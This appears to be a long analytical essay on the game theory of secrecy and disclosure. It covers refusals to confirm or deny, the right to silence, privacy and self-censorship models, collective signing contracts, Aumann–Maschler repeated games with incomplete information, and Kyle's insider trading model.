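*Privacy, Honesty, Imperfect Glomarizing* presents a trilemma in which people can have only two of the three things in its title. People want to Glomarize imperfectly because someone who did it perfectly could hardly hold a normal conversation. A commenter restates the trilemma more clearly, saying that anyone who can't Glomarize perfectly has to give up either honesty or privacy.

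According to another commenter, if a boy might be embarrassed for people to know he is learning the guitar, a parent who wanted to hide it perfectly would have to refuse to say whether he plays the guitar, the piano, football or any number of other things.

Partial refusal works better than the trilemma suggests, though. If four in five people with nothing to hide refuse to answer, the probability that someone who refuses is hiding something rises only from 5 per cent to 6.2 per cent. But people who refuse four harmless questions in five are unpleasant to talk to.

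A person can also publish her policy before she needs it. *Glomarization FAQ* was written mainly so that its author would have a public record from 2023 to show anyone who later met with a refusal and suspected it was an improvised excuse. This partly answers Yudkowsky's point about federal agents, because they can now read the policy, but they still have to believe that its author follows it. In a 2024 addendum, the author admits to some lapses in the heat of the moment and concludes that following the policy matters more than planning replies to elaborate hypothetical questions.

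Observers can also draw conclusions from the choice to publish a policy. A commenter on *Consistent Glomarization should be feasible* points out that people who often have something to conceal are more likely to adopt one. Suppose 5 per cent of the population have a secret, and they are twice as likely as everyone else to adopt the policy. Then 9.5 per cent of adopters have a secret, and an adopter can't bring suspicion back down to 5 per cent even by refusing every question.

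Several commenters on the same post think that refusing to confirm or deny does too much social harm. One argues that a refusal only creates suspicion among friends, and recommends changing the subject or lying. Another remembers a close friend's lie that helped end the friendship, and wonders whether an agreed convention would have prevented it, but says they would value a friendship with such a convention less.

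A third comment describes a gentler method that people already use. At a wedding, a friend noticed that the commenter's wife wasn't having her usual drink and asked whether she was pregnant. She was, and she smiled, said "yep" and took a sip of beer. The friend took it as a joke and didn't feel betrayed when she learned the truth. This kept the secret without a solemn refusal, but only because the friend, unlike a detective, didn't press for a serious answer.

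### How a right to silence could help the innocent

Police will draw conclusions from a suspect's silence whatever his policy is, but the law can forbid a jury to do so. Under the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution, jurors in a criminal trial generally may not treat a defendant's silence as evidence of guilt, whether in court or under police questioning. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham objected two centuries ago that a right to silence helps only the guilty, because innocent suspects want to explain themselves.

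Seidmann and Stein (2000), in *The Right to Silence Helps the Innocent*, accept that innocent suspects speak, but argue that they benefit when guilty suspects don't. Many innocent people can't prove their stories, and how far jurors believe them depends on how many guilty people tell similar stories. Fewer guilty people do so if they can safely stay silent.

In an example with invented numbers, police question 100 suspects against whom the evidence looks strong. Five are innocent but can't prove it, and 95 are guilty. For 19 of the guilty, the evidence turns out to be enough to convict them whatever they say. For another 19, it would expose a false story but wouldn't be enough to convict them if they said nothing. No suspect knows what evidence the police have. Jurors convict anyone they catch in a lie, and anyone else they think is at least 90 per cent likely to be guilty.

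If jurors may count silence as evidence of guilt, they convict everyone who stays silent, so guilty suspects have nothing to lose by lying. The evidence refutes 38 of their stories. Of the 62 stories left, 57 (92 per cent) are false and five are true. Jurors therefore convict all 100 suspects, including the five innocent ones.

If jurors must ignore silence, a guilty suspect who says nothing has a 20 per cent chance of conviction. One who lies has a 40 per cent chance, even if jurors believe every story that the evidence doesn't refute. All 95 guilty suspects therefore stay silent. Jurors can then trust the people who speak, so they acquit the five innocent suspects, but they also acquit 76 guilty ones. *The Miranda Right to Silence in Criminal Trial* (2005), which models the trial as a signalling game, also finds that the right reduces wrongful convictions but frees some guilty defendants.

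Seidmann and Stein call this an anti-pooling effect. A Glomar response has the opposite effect, because the agency refuses harmless requests along with sensitive ones so that a refusal reveals nothing. In the example, silence proves guilt, and the suspect is safe only because the law forbids jurors to act on it. The police may still act on it, and Seidmann and Stein expect them to concentrate on anyone who won't talk.

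Their argument depends on several assumptions. Suspects must be rational enough to compare their chances, and uncertain enough about the police evidence that a lie is risky. Jurors must really ignore silence, though they may punish an exposed lie. The prosecution must have to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. With a lower standard, jurors would convict more silent suspects on the evidence alone, and those suspects would go back to lying. Finally, the reward for confessing must be too small to attract many guilty suspects.

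Bibas (2003), in *The Right to Remain Silent Helps Only the Guilty*, replies that real suspects don't behave this way. Between 80 and 90 per cent of them talk to the police. Seidmann and Stein knew this, and attributed it partly to the common error of underrating risks that seem remote, such as police later exposing a lie. Bibas thinks talking is often rational. Only about 6 per cent of felony defendants go to trial, so most suspects care more about the charges and the plea bargain than about what a jury may infer. A drug courier who confesses immediately can help the police catch the people she works for, and may get a much shorter sentence. If the evidence against a suspect is weak, he may do best to lie, because a successful lie sends the police after someone else.

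In one American study that Bibas cites, about 12 per cent of suspects invoked their rights, 42 per cent incriminated themselves, and 46 per cent denied guilt or said nothing incriminating. We can use these figures for a rough estimate of how much the right to silence might raise the share of denials that are true. Suppose 20 suspects in 100 are innocent and all of them are among the 46, whose statements we can treat as denials. Then 43 per cent of denials are true. If the 12 silent suspects were all guilty and would have denied it without the right, the share would fall to 34 per cent.

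On these assumptions, innocent suspects become somewhat more credible, but jurors still have good reason to doubt them. The true gain in credibility is probably smaller. Seidmann and Stein themselves think many guilty suspects would do best to stay silent even without the right, and those suspects would not have made false denials anyway.

*The Effects of a Right to Silence* (Seidmann, 2005) offers some more favourable evidence. In its formal model, suspects don't know what witnesses have reported, and the right can reduce wrongful convictions. It may also lower the overall conviction rate without changing how many suspects confess. Seidmann reports that the best available data are inconsistent with competing models but not with his. This gives his model useful support, but it doesn't show that jurors find innocent suspects any more believable.

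The low rate of silence may also reflect defendants' doubt that the court will respect the right, which is a simpler explanation than irrationality. *The Miranda Right to Silence in Criminal Trial* finds that the right changes how many defendants stay silent only if they are completely confident that the court will respect it. Otherwise, guilty defendants still prefer to claim innocence. Defendants have some reason for doubt, since Seidmann and Stein acknowledge that jurors may hold silence against a defendant even when the prosecutor can't ask them to.

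## Private views and the choices that expose them

Nobody can make a future employer ignore what an applicant reads, although a judge can tell jurors to ignore a defendant's silence. Gradwohl and Smorodinsky study this worry with an example in which Alice has political views instead of a card. She is equally likely to lean left or right, and she follows one of two political blogs. Following the one she agrees with is worth 1 to her, and following the other is worth 0. She also loses 2|p − ½|, where p is the probability an observer assigns to her leaning left. She loses nothing if he has learned nothing, and 1 if he is certain of her views, even if he is wrong.

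### Three equilibria and a coin

Suppose Alice always reads the blog she agrees with. The observer then learns her views, so she gains 1 from the blog and loses 1 from exposure, for a total of 0. If she read the other blog, he would be just as certain that she held the opposite view. She would still lose 1 but gain nothing from the blog, for a total of −1, so truthfulness is an equilibrium.

In another equilibrium, Alice reads the right-wing blog whatever her views. The observer learns nothing from her choice, so a right-leaning Alice gets 1 and a left-leaning Alice gets 0. If he would take any reader of the left-wing blog for a leftist, a left-leaning Alice who switched would gain 1 from the blog and lose 1 from exposure, so she has no reason to switch. The same reasoning applies to an equilibrium in which she always reads the left-wing blog. Both equilibria depend on the observer being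 certain about the views of anyone who switches. If he were only 90 per cent sure, she would lose 0.8 from exposure and do better by switching.

If Alice chose a blog by tossing a coin, she would get ½ on average whatever her views, which is more than the 0 she gets from being truthful. But the observer would then learn nothing about her views from the blog she reads, so once she knows them, she can ignore the coin, read her own side's blog and get 1. He can't detect this, because he expects to see each blog half the time.

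No other random policy is an equilibrium either. A left-leaning Alice would randomise only if both blogs were worth the same to her, so her loss from exposure would have to be 1 greater with the left-wing blog. The observer would then be certain of her views after seeing that blog and completely unsure after seeing the other, so his posteriors couldn't average to ½. The same argument applies to a right-leaning Alice. Reading the other side's blog every time also fails, since it gives her −1 and she could get 0 by switching.

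Truthfulness remains an equilibrium however large the penalty for exposure. If the penalty for full exposure rose from 1 to 100, each type would get −99 by reading her own side's blog and −100 by switching. Both types would much prefer the coin, but neither can make the observer less certain by departing from truthfulness on her own.

### Concealing only part of the secret

With Gradwohl and Smorodinsky's loss, the coin is as good as any policy Alice could commit to. If she starts from a coin toss and reads her own side's blog one percentage point more often, she gains 0.01 from the blog and loses 0.02 from exposure. The result changes if small leaks do little harm. Let Alice read her own side's blog with probability t, so that the observer gives probability t to her agreeing with whatever she reads, and let exposure cost (2t − 1)². Her average payoff is then

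t − (2t − 1)².

| Probability of reading her own side's blog | Value of the blog | Cost of exposure | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 5/8 | 0.625 | 0.0625 | 0.5625 |
| 3/4 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The slope, 1 − 4(2t − 1), is zero at t = 5/8, where she averages 9/16. Policies that treat the two types differently do no better. Alice's best policy therefore leaks a little information, unlike the card player's, which leaked none.

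Without commitment, though, Alice can't keep to the 5/8 policy. Under that policy, exposure lowers her payoff by 1/16 whichever blog she reads. Once she knows her views, her own side's blog gives her 15/16 and the other gives her −1/16, so she always reads her own side's. An observer who foresees this becomes certain of her views, and she gets 0. The only equilibria are the same three as before. The better ones average ½, and only people who happen to agree with the common blog receive any of it. Commitment would therefore raise her average payoff by 1/16. An updateless Alice would follow the 5/8 policy even without commitment.

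Statisticians call a rule like this *randomised response*, and people sometimes have reason to follow one even if they haven't committed to it. *Privacy Games* (Chen, Sheffet and Vadhan, 2020) studies agents who guard a secret because of a payment between them and the observer, not because they dislike exposure. Randomised response is the agent's equilibrium strategy under one payment rule, but under some others she might not randomise at all.

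### When people who want privacy can hide

The blog example is a *perception game*, in which the agent's payoff depends directly on the observer's belief. Its equilibria are like perfect Bayesian equilibria, except that different types may expect different reactions to an act that no type takes. For example, a left-leaning Alice may fear a conservative boss, while a right-leaning Alice may fear a liberal one. Gradwohl and Smorodinsky prove that an equilibrium exists if the payoff changes continuously with the belief. An equilibrium may not exist if the payoff jumps, as it may when the observer acts only if the belief is above some threshold.

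They define a desire for privacy in two ways:

- An agent is *anonymity-seeking* if, whatever her type and act, no belief suits her better than the prior. Someone whom others know to watch pornography may still want them to remain unsure which kind.
- An agent is *identification-averse* if, whatever her type and act, no belief is worse for her than certainty about her true type. Someone hiding from a stalker fits this definition, and she would welcome a false lead about where she lives.

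Alice in the blog example fits both definitions, but the card player fits neither because she is happy for Bob to know about a Low card.

All types of an anonymity-seeking agent can pool on one act exactly when no type has an alternative that she would prefer whatever the observer believed about either choice. For an identification-averse agent, this means that each type likes the common act, with the observer still at his prior, at least as much as taking any other act and being fully exposed. If the condition holds, the observer can deter departures by drawing a conclusion that the agent dislikes; otherwise, some type will depart whatever he would conclude. For example, if Alice's favourite blog were worth 1.20, she would get at least 0.20 from reading it and at most 0 from reading the other, so pooling would fail.

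People can also be unable to hide their views because others don't mind revealing theirs. Suppose that four readers in five don't mind exposure, and that full exposure costs the others 2. Of 100 readers, 50 lean left, and the 40 of them who don't mind exposure read the left-wing blog. If the other ten left-leaning readers choose the right-wing blog, it has 60 readers, of whom 50 lean right. The observer is then 5/6 sure that each of the ten leans right, which costs them 1.33 each. Any of them would do better to read the left-wing blog, for a payoff of 1 − 2, or −1. In this example, truthfulness is the only equilibrium once more than two thirds of readers don't mind exposure.

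If enough people are unconcerned about privacy, everyone else reveals herself too, a result Gradwohl and Smorodinsky call the "tyranny of the majority". Their theorem assumes that every act is some type's favourite, and that each type gains more from her own favourite act than from the privacy she would get by passing for another type. Mark Zuckerberg defended making Facebook posts public by default on the grounds that people had become comfortable with sharing. Gradwohl and Smorodinsky use their result to reply that some of those who share may mind a great deal, but have too few people to hide among.

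### What people leave unsaid

What people say usually exposes their views more directly than what they read. *Self-Censorship in Public Discourse* (Loury, 1994) describes listeners who are unsure of a speaker's motives and try to infer her deepest commitments from her words. Speakers expect this and choose their words accordingly, with good reason, because groups punish members who seem not to share their values (*Self-censorship*, 1993, an excerpt from the same essay).

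An example with invented numbers shows how this can reinforce itself. Suppose 90 members of a group of 100 are loyal to its values and ten aren't. All ten disloyal members and 30 of the loyal ones think a certain policy is a mistake. If all 40 say so, a critic has a 25 per cent chance of being disloyal. Suppose 20 of the loyal critics stop speaking to avoid that suspicion. The chance rises to 50 per cent, which silences another eight loyal critics. Only 12 critics are left, and ten of them (83 per cent) are disloyal.

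At each stage, the listeners are right that critics are more likely to be disloyal. But the group hears from only 12 of the 40 people who oppose the policy, and it has reason to distrust those 12. Loury warns that a group may take a disastrous course that many members thought unwise from the start, because nobody can criticise it any longer. He also expects euphemism and platitude to replace frank discussion. If people repeat a platitude whatever they think, it reveals nothing about their views, much like a refusal to confirm or deny.

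In *Self-Censorship*, a book that reprints and updates the essay, Loury urges as many people as possible to be braver. In the example, if all 28 silent critics spoke again, suspicion would fall back to 25 per cent. But if only one did, it would fall only from 83 to 77 per cent, and she would then bear that suspicion herself.

Even someone who shares her listener's goals may hide the truth. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) models an adviser who wants exactly what the decision maker wants, but the decision maker can't be sure of this because some advisers are biased towards one option. For example, a social scientist who finds that an affirmative action programme doesn't work may worry that saying so will make her look prejudiced.

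Suppose one adviser in five is biased and always recommends scrapping the programme. The others know whether it works, and there is an even chance that it does. If they tell the truth, a decision maker who always follows the advice will be right 90 per cent of the time. When he hears "keep it", he knows the adviser is unbiased. When he hears "scrap it", the probability that she is unbiased falls from 80 to 67 per cent.

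An unbiased adviser who knows that the programme doesn't work can therefore raise this probability from 67 to 100 per cent by saying "keep it", and she will if she cares enough about her reputation. But once unbiased advisers always say "keep it", the decision maker learns nothing about the programme from any adviser. Biased advisers can no longer influence him by saying "scrap it", so if they also care about their reputation, they say "keep it" too. He is then right only half the time and has lost a way to tell which advisers are biased. Morris shows that when advisers care enough about their reputation, there is no informative equilibrium.

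This can happen even if the adviser isn't vain. In a repeated version of the model, Morris finds that the adviser cares about her reputation because she wants the decision maker to listen to her later.

By the ex ante standard, her lie is a mistake. If an unbiased adviser could commit to telling the truth, others would put the probability that she is unbiased at 67 per cent half the time and 100 per cent the other half. That averages 83 per cent, compared with 80 per cent if everyone says the same thing, and the decisions would be better too. So unlike the card player, who would want to commit to secrecy, this adviser would want to commit to openness.

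A listener can also learn from lies. *Good Lies* (2019) studies experts who differ in both ability and bias. If they all tell the truth, the decision maker learns only about their ability, whereas some misreporting also reveals who is biased. This can help her if she cares enough about future choices, but only when the lies come mainly from biased experts. The lies that Morris's unbiased adviser tells to protect her reputation don't provide that benefit.

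### Hiding the act

If nobody could see which blog Alice read, she would read her own side's blog, whichever side that was, and get the full payoff of 1. Gradwohl and Smorodinsky show that hiding actions never harms a single agent who wants anonymity, because she can do what she likes while the observer keeps the belief that suits her best.

Daughety and Reinganum (2010), in *Public Goods, Social Pressure, and the Choice Between Privacy and Publicity*, call this *privacy of action*. It lets different types act differently and still look alike. Their model covers people who want esteem rather than anonymity. Consider donors to a charity. In private, a donor of type θ prefers to give θ more than some minimum, and giving δ more than she prefers costs her δ²/2. She also gets β for each unit of generosity that others credit her with. If donations are public, each type gives more than she would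 like, so that less generous people can't pass for her. The extra amount satisfies

δ = β[1 − exp(−(θ + δ)/β)].

This contest doesn't change average esteem, because observers' beliefs average to the prior and esteem is linear in those beliefs. Donors therefore lose an average of E[δ²]/2, and the only social gain is the extra money for the charity. If each unit increase in the average donation is worth k to everyone, publicity is better when k exceeds E[δ²]/(2E[δ]).

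Suppose types are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and β is 1. The most generous donor gives 1 above the minimum in private and about 1.84 in public. Publicity raises the average donation by about 0.65, at an average cost of 0.22, so publicity is worthwhile if k is above roughly 0.35.

Not everyone will agree with that verdict, because privacy helps less generous donors by hiding them among the rest, while the most generous want others to see what they give. When k is 0.36, publicity is slightly better on average, but the median donor prefers privacy. In an earlier draft, *Privacy, Publicity, and Choice*, Daughety and Reinganum (2008) show that there is always a range of k values where ex ante and interim preferences conflict like this.

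The case for privacy is stronger when people disapprove of something that benefits others. Treatment for addiction helps the patient and those around her, but employers who learn of it may think her unreliable. When employers can see who gets treatment, people get too little of it. Daughety and Reinganum find that privacy is always better in such cases. Privacy is also always better when people admire something harmful, because publicity encourages more of it. When people disapprove of something harmful, publicity can be worthwhile if the harm is great enough, which is the argument for shaming.

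In this model, letting each person choose whether to reveal her act can be the best policy only if strict privacy or strict publicity is hard enough to enforce. The most generous people gain the most esteem by revealing what they give, but they also exceed their preferred donation by the most, so each extra unit they give is a greater burden to them.

Both models leave out the observer's own interests. The legal scholar Richard Posner compared hiding facts about oneself to selling a product fraudulently, because employers and lenders who lack those facts make worse decisions. An employer who can't see criminal records may hire the wrong person, and a lender who can't see past debts may charge a safe borrower too much.

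Secrecy can even hurt people who value their privacy. Gradwohl and Smorodinsky give an example with two players who each care what the other learns about them. In one equilibrium, a player of one type gets a payoff of 3 and could get 4 by acting differently, but that would reveal her type. She doesn't do it if the loss of privacy lowers her payoff by more than 1. Both types of both players end up better off than they would if no one minded exposure, because the fear of revealing their types keeps them to acts that benefit everyone. Gradwohl and Smorodinsky (2019), in *Privacy, Patience, and Protection*, find that hiding acts from outsiders in repeated games can similarly limit or even eliminate the chance of an efficient outcome.

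### Publishing names together

The silent critics in Loury's problem need a way to rejoin the discussion at the same time. *Safe Collective Expression with Social Assurance Contracts* (Cashman, 2026) proposes a *social assurance contract*, which privately collects signatures for a controversial statement, such as an objection to an employer's policy. The organiser publishes the signatures all at once, and only if there are enough to protect the people who signed (for example, 200 employees). If too few sign, the organiser destroys the list and nobody learns who was on it.

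Cashman illustrates the problem with five employees. One has already signed a public letter and is willing to be the only signer. The others will sign only if the letter has enough names, counting their own: one needs two names, another needs three, and the last two need five each. The employees who need two and three can safely sign in turn, which brings the total to three. If either of the last two then signed alone, the letter would have only four names, so neither signs, although all five would be safe if both signed together. A contract overcomes this *exposure barrier* by holding both signatures until it can publish them together. Someone who needs six names could then sign publicly.

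Asking the last two to sign at noon doesn't guarantee their safety, since one may sign while the other changes her mind. Cashman proves that no purely public procedure can get past the barrier and also guarantee that nobody ever appears in a group too small to protect her. Whoever publishes the names must already hold a private endorsement from everyone else it newly names. Each endorsement must permit publication of that exact statement under the stated condition. A lawyer, a trusted colleague or a cryptographic system could hold the endorsements.

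The theorem assumes that extra names never make a signer less safe, and that any one person may follow through when the others don't. It covers only institutions that name people with their permission. If signers will accept some risk, a public call to action may be enough. Suppose each of 100 people will independently turn up with probability 0.9, and they need 80 to be safe. Cashman's formula gives at most a 14 per cent chance that fewer than 80 turn up. With 1,000 people and a threshold of 800, the limit is about two in a billion. But this calculation would no longer hold if a threat frightened many people at once, because their decisions would not be independent.

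A contract replaces the risk of a poor turnout with the risk of a leak. If an employer steals the list, he learns who signed, but the signers don't get the public support that was supposed to protect them. Cryptography can prevent any single person from reading the list, though an employer may still work out who signed from how the organisers recruited them.

People must also want to sign. If signing is free, secret and secure, it can't leave anyone worse off. But even a small burden creates an equilibrium in which nobody signs because nobody expects the others to. In an experiment that Cashman cites, university students voted on whether transgender women should compete in women's college sports. Linking names to votes discouraged students from expressing controversial views, and their willingness to reveal their votes depended on how many others agreed. This supports the idea that people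 are bolder when others agree with them, but it doesn't show how many employees would entrust their names to a contract.

A contract could also change what listeners infer in the group of 100. If all 40 critics signed, each would face a 25 per cent suspicion of disloyalty, compared with 83 per cent when only 12 speak. A threshold of 30 would ensure that at least 20 signers were loyal, so suspicion could never exceed one in three. But a signer's safety would depend on who signed as well as how many, and an extra disloyal name could make her less safe, contrary to Cashman's assumption. He suggests that a contract could require a minimum number of signers from particular groups, such as 100 tenured professors among 500 signatures. Loury's critics would need a similar quota of people whose loyalty nobody doubts.

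## Using a secret again and again

Someone who signs a controversial letter reveals her views once. An officer who has broken an enemy code can use her secret many times, but the enemy may learn something about it from each use. She gains nothing from breaking the code if she never acts on what she reads, but if she acts on all of it, the enemy will soon change the code.

The mathematics of this problem comes from Cold War research on arms control. Between 1966 and 1968, Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler wrote reports on it for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, partly with Richard Stearns. The first was about gradual disarmament. Sorin, in *Reviews and Comments*, recalls that game theorists often cited these reports but could hardly get hold of them until they appeared as a book in 1995.

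In the simplest version, chance picks one of several payoff tables, and only the first player learns which. The two players then use that table in every round. Each round, she picks a row while the second player picks a column. Both see the two choices, but he doesn't see the payoffs, which would reveal the table. Whatever she gains, he loses, and both care only about their average payoff over a very long time. The table, or *state*, is her type, and he is the observer.

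### Two simple games

Suppose the two states are equally likely. In state 1, the row player gets 1 if she plays Top and the column player plays Left. In state 2, she gets 1 if she plays Bottom and he plays Right. She gets 0 in every other case.

If they played only once, she would play Top in state 1 and Bottom in state 2. Whichever column he chose, she would get 1 in one state and 0 in the other, an average of 1/2. But if they play repeatedly, her row in the first round reveals the state to him. From the second round on, he plays Right in state 1 and Left in state 2, and she gets nothing.

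She could instead ignore her secret and toss a coin every round. She would then earn 1/4 per round on average whatever he does, and he would learn nothing. Over three rounds she expects 3/4 in total from the coin, more than the 1/2 she expects from using the secret at once. She does better still if she tosses the coin until the last round and uses the secret then, when he has no time left to respond. Over 100 rounds she can expect 25.25 points from this plan, compared with 25 for someone who didn't know the state. *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (Renault, 2018) explains that the informed player's average falls towards 1/4 as the game gets longer, so her secret adds nothing to her average in the long run.

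If the signs are reversed, she loses 1 wherever she used to gain 1. Because she knows the state, she can avoid the bad row every time by playing Bottom in state 1 and Top in state 2, which always gives her 0. He learns the state in the first round but can't use it against her. If she ignored the secret, she would lose 1/4 per round, so she should use it openly from the start.

### Giving away part of the secret

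In a third game, he has three columns, and the payoffs to her are as follows.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1, Top | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| State 1, Bottom | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| State 2, Top | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| State 2, Bottom | 0 | 4 | 2 |

Her row matters only when he plays Right. If she plays Top in state 1 and Bottom in state 2, she averages 2 in the first round whatever he does. But her choice reveals the state, so he can then hold her to 0 by playing Middle in state 1 and Left in state 2. If she ignores the secret, he plays Right every time. Her gains in one state then cancel her losses in the other, so she again averages 0.

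She can do better by choosing a row at random once, with odds that depend on the state, and playing it for the rest of the game. In state 1 she picks Top with probability 3/4, and in state 2 with probability 1/4. In 200 games, 100 in each state, she would pick Top in 75 of the state 1 games and 25 of the state 2 games, so when he sees Top, he thinks state 1 has probability 3/4. When he sees Bottom, he thinks it has probability 1/4. Her row never changes after that, so he learns nothing more.

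In the 100 games in which she picked Top, Left gives her 4 in 75 of them and 0 in the others, an average of 3. Middle and Right each give her an average of 1. If she picked Bottom, the averages are 1 for Left, 3 for Middle and 1 for Right. So she gets at least 1 per round on average, indefinitely, whereas full secrecy or full disclosure would give her nothing in the long run.

| Game | Using the secret openly | Ignoring it | Best long-run average |
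|---|---|---|---|
| First game | 1/2 once, then 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Signs reversed | 0 every time | −1/4 | 0 |
| Three columns | 2 once, then 0 | 0 | 1 |

### The concave envelope

A single rule covers all three games. Let q be the probability he assigns to state 1, and let u(q) be what she can secure per round if she plays the same way in both states. Then u(q) is the value of the table formed by averaging the two states' tables with weights q and 1 − q.

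- In the first game, u(q) = q(1 − q), a hump with its top at 1/2.
- With the signs reversed, u(q) = −q(1 − q), a dip.
- In the game with three columns, u(q) is the smallest of 4q, 4 − 4q and |4q − 2|. Its graph looks like an M, with peaks of height 1 at 1/4 and 3/4 and a valley that reaches 0 at 1/2.

The *concave envelope* of u, written cav u, is the lowest concave curve that never falls below it. It follows the line of a string pulled tight over the graph. Over a hump the string lies on the graph, over the dip it runs straight from end to end at height 0, and over the M it runs flat from one peak to the other at height 1. In symbols,

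cav u(q) = max Σ P(s) u(μ(s)), where Σ P(s) μ(s) = q.

Here s is a signal, P(s) is how often she sends it, and μ(s) is his posterior probability for state 1 after seeing it. The maximum runs over every set of posteriors that averages to the prior. Aumann and Maschler's theorem is that the long-run value of the game is cav u(q).

Half of the proof consists of building the signal. Given any posteriors that average to the prior, Bayes' rule gives the odds that produce them:

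π(s | t) = P(s) μ(t | s) / p(t).

For the posterior of 3/4 in the example, this is ½ × ¾ ÷ ½ = ¾, so she picks Top with probability 3/4 in state 1. If the prior were 0.4, she would need the posterior of 3/4 only 30 per cent of the time, so she would pick Top with probability 0.56 in state 1 and 0.125 in state 2. If the prior is below 1/4 or above 3/4, the string already touches the graph, and she should ignore her secret. After sending the signal, she plays the best row or mixture for the averaged table and reveals nothing more. This guarantees her at least cav u(q).

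The other half shows that she can't do better in the long run. In a game of opposed interests with a fixed number of rounds, we can suppose he knows her policy because, by the minmax theorem, the game has the same value whether or not he does. He updates his posterior every round and plays the best column for the averaged table at that posterior. She can then beat u in a round only if her choice of row depends on the state. That dependence also moves his posterior, and Renault shows that her extra gain is at most the size of that movement times the largest payoff in the tables.

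His posterior can't go on moving for ever. Its expected value tomorrow is always its value today, so the expected squares of its changes add up, over the whole game, to at most q(1 − q). At an even prior that is 1/4. Using the secret openly moves him from 1/2 to 0 or 1 and spends all of this at once, while the signal in the three-column game spends 1/16. Spread over T rounds, the limit leaves very little extra gain for each:

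cav u(q) ≤ average value over T rounds ≤ cav u(q) + 2M√(q(1 − q))/√T,

where M is the largest payoff. Apart from this extra gain, she gets the average of u at his successive posteriors. These average to the prior, so the result can't exceed cav u(q). In the three-column game, the formula puts her average over 10,000 rounds between 1 and 1.04.

The result depends partly on how the players weigh different rounds. Bar Castellon Koltun, Lehrer and Solan (2025) replace the long-run average with other payoffs that depend only on how play goes eventually. They prove that the most the informed player can guarantee is still the concave envelope, but they give an example in which the observer can't guarantee that she gets no more than that.

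Kamenica and Gentzkow found the same envelope in 2011 for a sender who faces a single decision. Their prosecutor's payoff jumps from 0 to 1 when the judge's belief in guilt reaches 1/2, so a string over its graph rises in a straight line up to that point. At the prior of 0.3 the string's height is 0.6, which is his conviction rate of 60 per cent, and the formula for π gives 3/7 as the share of innocent defendants he incriminates. The rule that convex payoffs favour disclosure and concave ones favour silence covers two cases. The string touches the graph only at its ends in the first case and everywhere in the second. In *Games with incomplete information*, Forges (2019) argues that Aumann and Maschler's games supply the basic tools for studying persuasion in a single encounter, whether or not the sender can lie.

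### Why the informed player needs no promise

The prosecutor has to commit to his investigation. The row player also follows a random policy after learning her secret, but she doesn't have to commit to it. She faces two temptations to deviate from it, and the observer's own interest removes the first.

In state 1 she is supposed to pick Top three times in four. She would abandon these odds if one row gave her a higher average payoff than the other. Suppose he plays Middle or Right with equal probability after seeing Top, and Left or Right with equal probability after seeing Bottom. In state 1, Top then gives her 0 or 2 and Bottom gives her 4 or −2, so both average 1. The same is true in state 2, so she has no reason to change the odds in either state. He is willing to play this way because, at each of his posteriors, the two columns he mixes give him the same expected loss.

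The second temptation is to use the rest of the secret later. Suppose the state is 2 and her random choice was Top. If she switches to Bottom for one round while he is still mixing Middle and Right, she averages 3 in that round instead of 1. If only one round were left, she would have no reason not to switch.

In a long game, he can respond to the switch. He keeps two running averages, one of what she would have earned if the state were 1 and one of what she would have earned if it were 2. He can calculate both from the tables and the choices each player has made. When the average for state 2 rises above 1, he plays as though the state were 2 and chooses Left, which pays her nothing in that state. If both averages are above 1, he weights the states by how far each average exceeds it. David Blackwell proved in 1956 that a player can steer averages in this way, and Elon Kohlberg showed in 1975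 that doing so is optimal for the uninformed player. Her average in either state ends up at most slightly above 1, and over T rounds the excess shrinks as 1/√T.

So each type already gets as much as it could by departing from the policy, and interim choice agrees with ex ante choice. This is partly due to repetition, which gives him time to react and makes the effect of the opening signal and any later lapse on the average negligible. It also depends on the players having directly opposed interests. The prosecutor and the judge don't, so no judge has a reason to choose verdicts that leave the prosecutor indifferent between incriminating an innocent defendant and clearing her.

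When interests are only partly opposed, signalling again needs some other support. Aumann, Maschler and Stearns also studied repeated games of this kind, and required the signals to meet a "no cheating" condition. Best and Quigley (2017) study a patient sender who talks to a series of short-lived receivers and can't commit to how he will report each new state. Frechette (2017) classifies messages backed by neither proof nor commitment as *cheap talk*. Such a sender has to rely on his record to be believed, and how much he can gain from systematic dishonesty depends on the institutions that keep that record.

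Unlike Alice with her cards, the informed row player doesn't need the observer to know her policy. Even if he completely misunderstands it, she still secures her average of 1 and he can only lose more, because every column gives her at least 1 on average after either row.

### Other rivals and other secrets

An informed player may want to use the same secret against two rivals at once. *Information Spillover in Multiple Zero-sum Games* (2021) shows that she may not get the full value from both, because the games may require different signals and each rival sees everything she does. Suppose she plays the first game against one rival and the three-column game against another, with the same state in both. The separate values are 1/4 and 1, or 1.25 in total. But the signal that earns her 1 in the three-column game also moves the other rival's posterior to 1/4 or 3/4, where the first game is worth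 only 3/16, so she gets about 1.19 in total.

When each player has a secret, waiting becomes valuable. If the column player knows the row player's policy, he can play for a long time without using his own secret, learn almost everything her policy will ever reveal, and only then begin to use what he knows. Renault describes a game by Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir in which the highest payoff the row player can guarantee herself is −1/4, while the lowest payoff the column player can hold her to is 0. That game has no single long-run value, because each player would do better to choose a policy after learning the other's.

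### Trading behind noise

So far the observer has seen every act perfectly. *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information and Short-Run Players* (Waizmann, 2022) replaces him with a succession of short-lived observers. The envelope result still holds if they see past actions perfectly. If they see them imperfectly, the informed player can earn strictly more than she would against one long-lived opponent with the same imperfect view.

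The best-known example of an imperfect view comes from financial markets. *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle, 1985) models an insider who knows what an asset is worth. Noise traders buy and sell the asset for reasons unrelated to its value. Market makers see only the total of all orders and, because they compete, set the price equal to the value they expect given that total.

In the one-period version, let m be the value that market makers expect beforehand, D the standard deviation of the value around m, and N the standard deviation of the noise traders' total order. All the random quantities follow the normal distribution. If the insider knows that the asset is worth v, she buys

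x = (v − m) N/D

units, or sells if this is negative. The market makers set the price at m plus D/(2N) times the total order. Each choice is the best answer to the other. An extra unit raises the price she pays on all her units, which stops her from buying more, and her rule in turn determines what an order says about the value. Bulatov, Kyle and Livdan prove that this is the only equilibrium of the one-period model, even if the insider may use rules that aren't straight lines.

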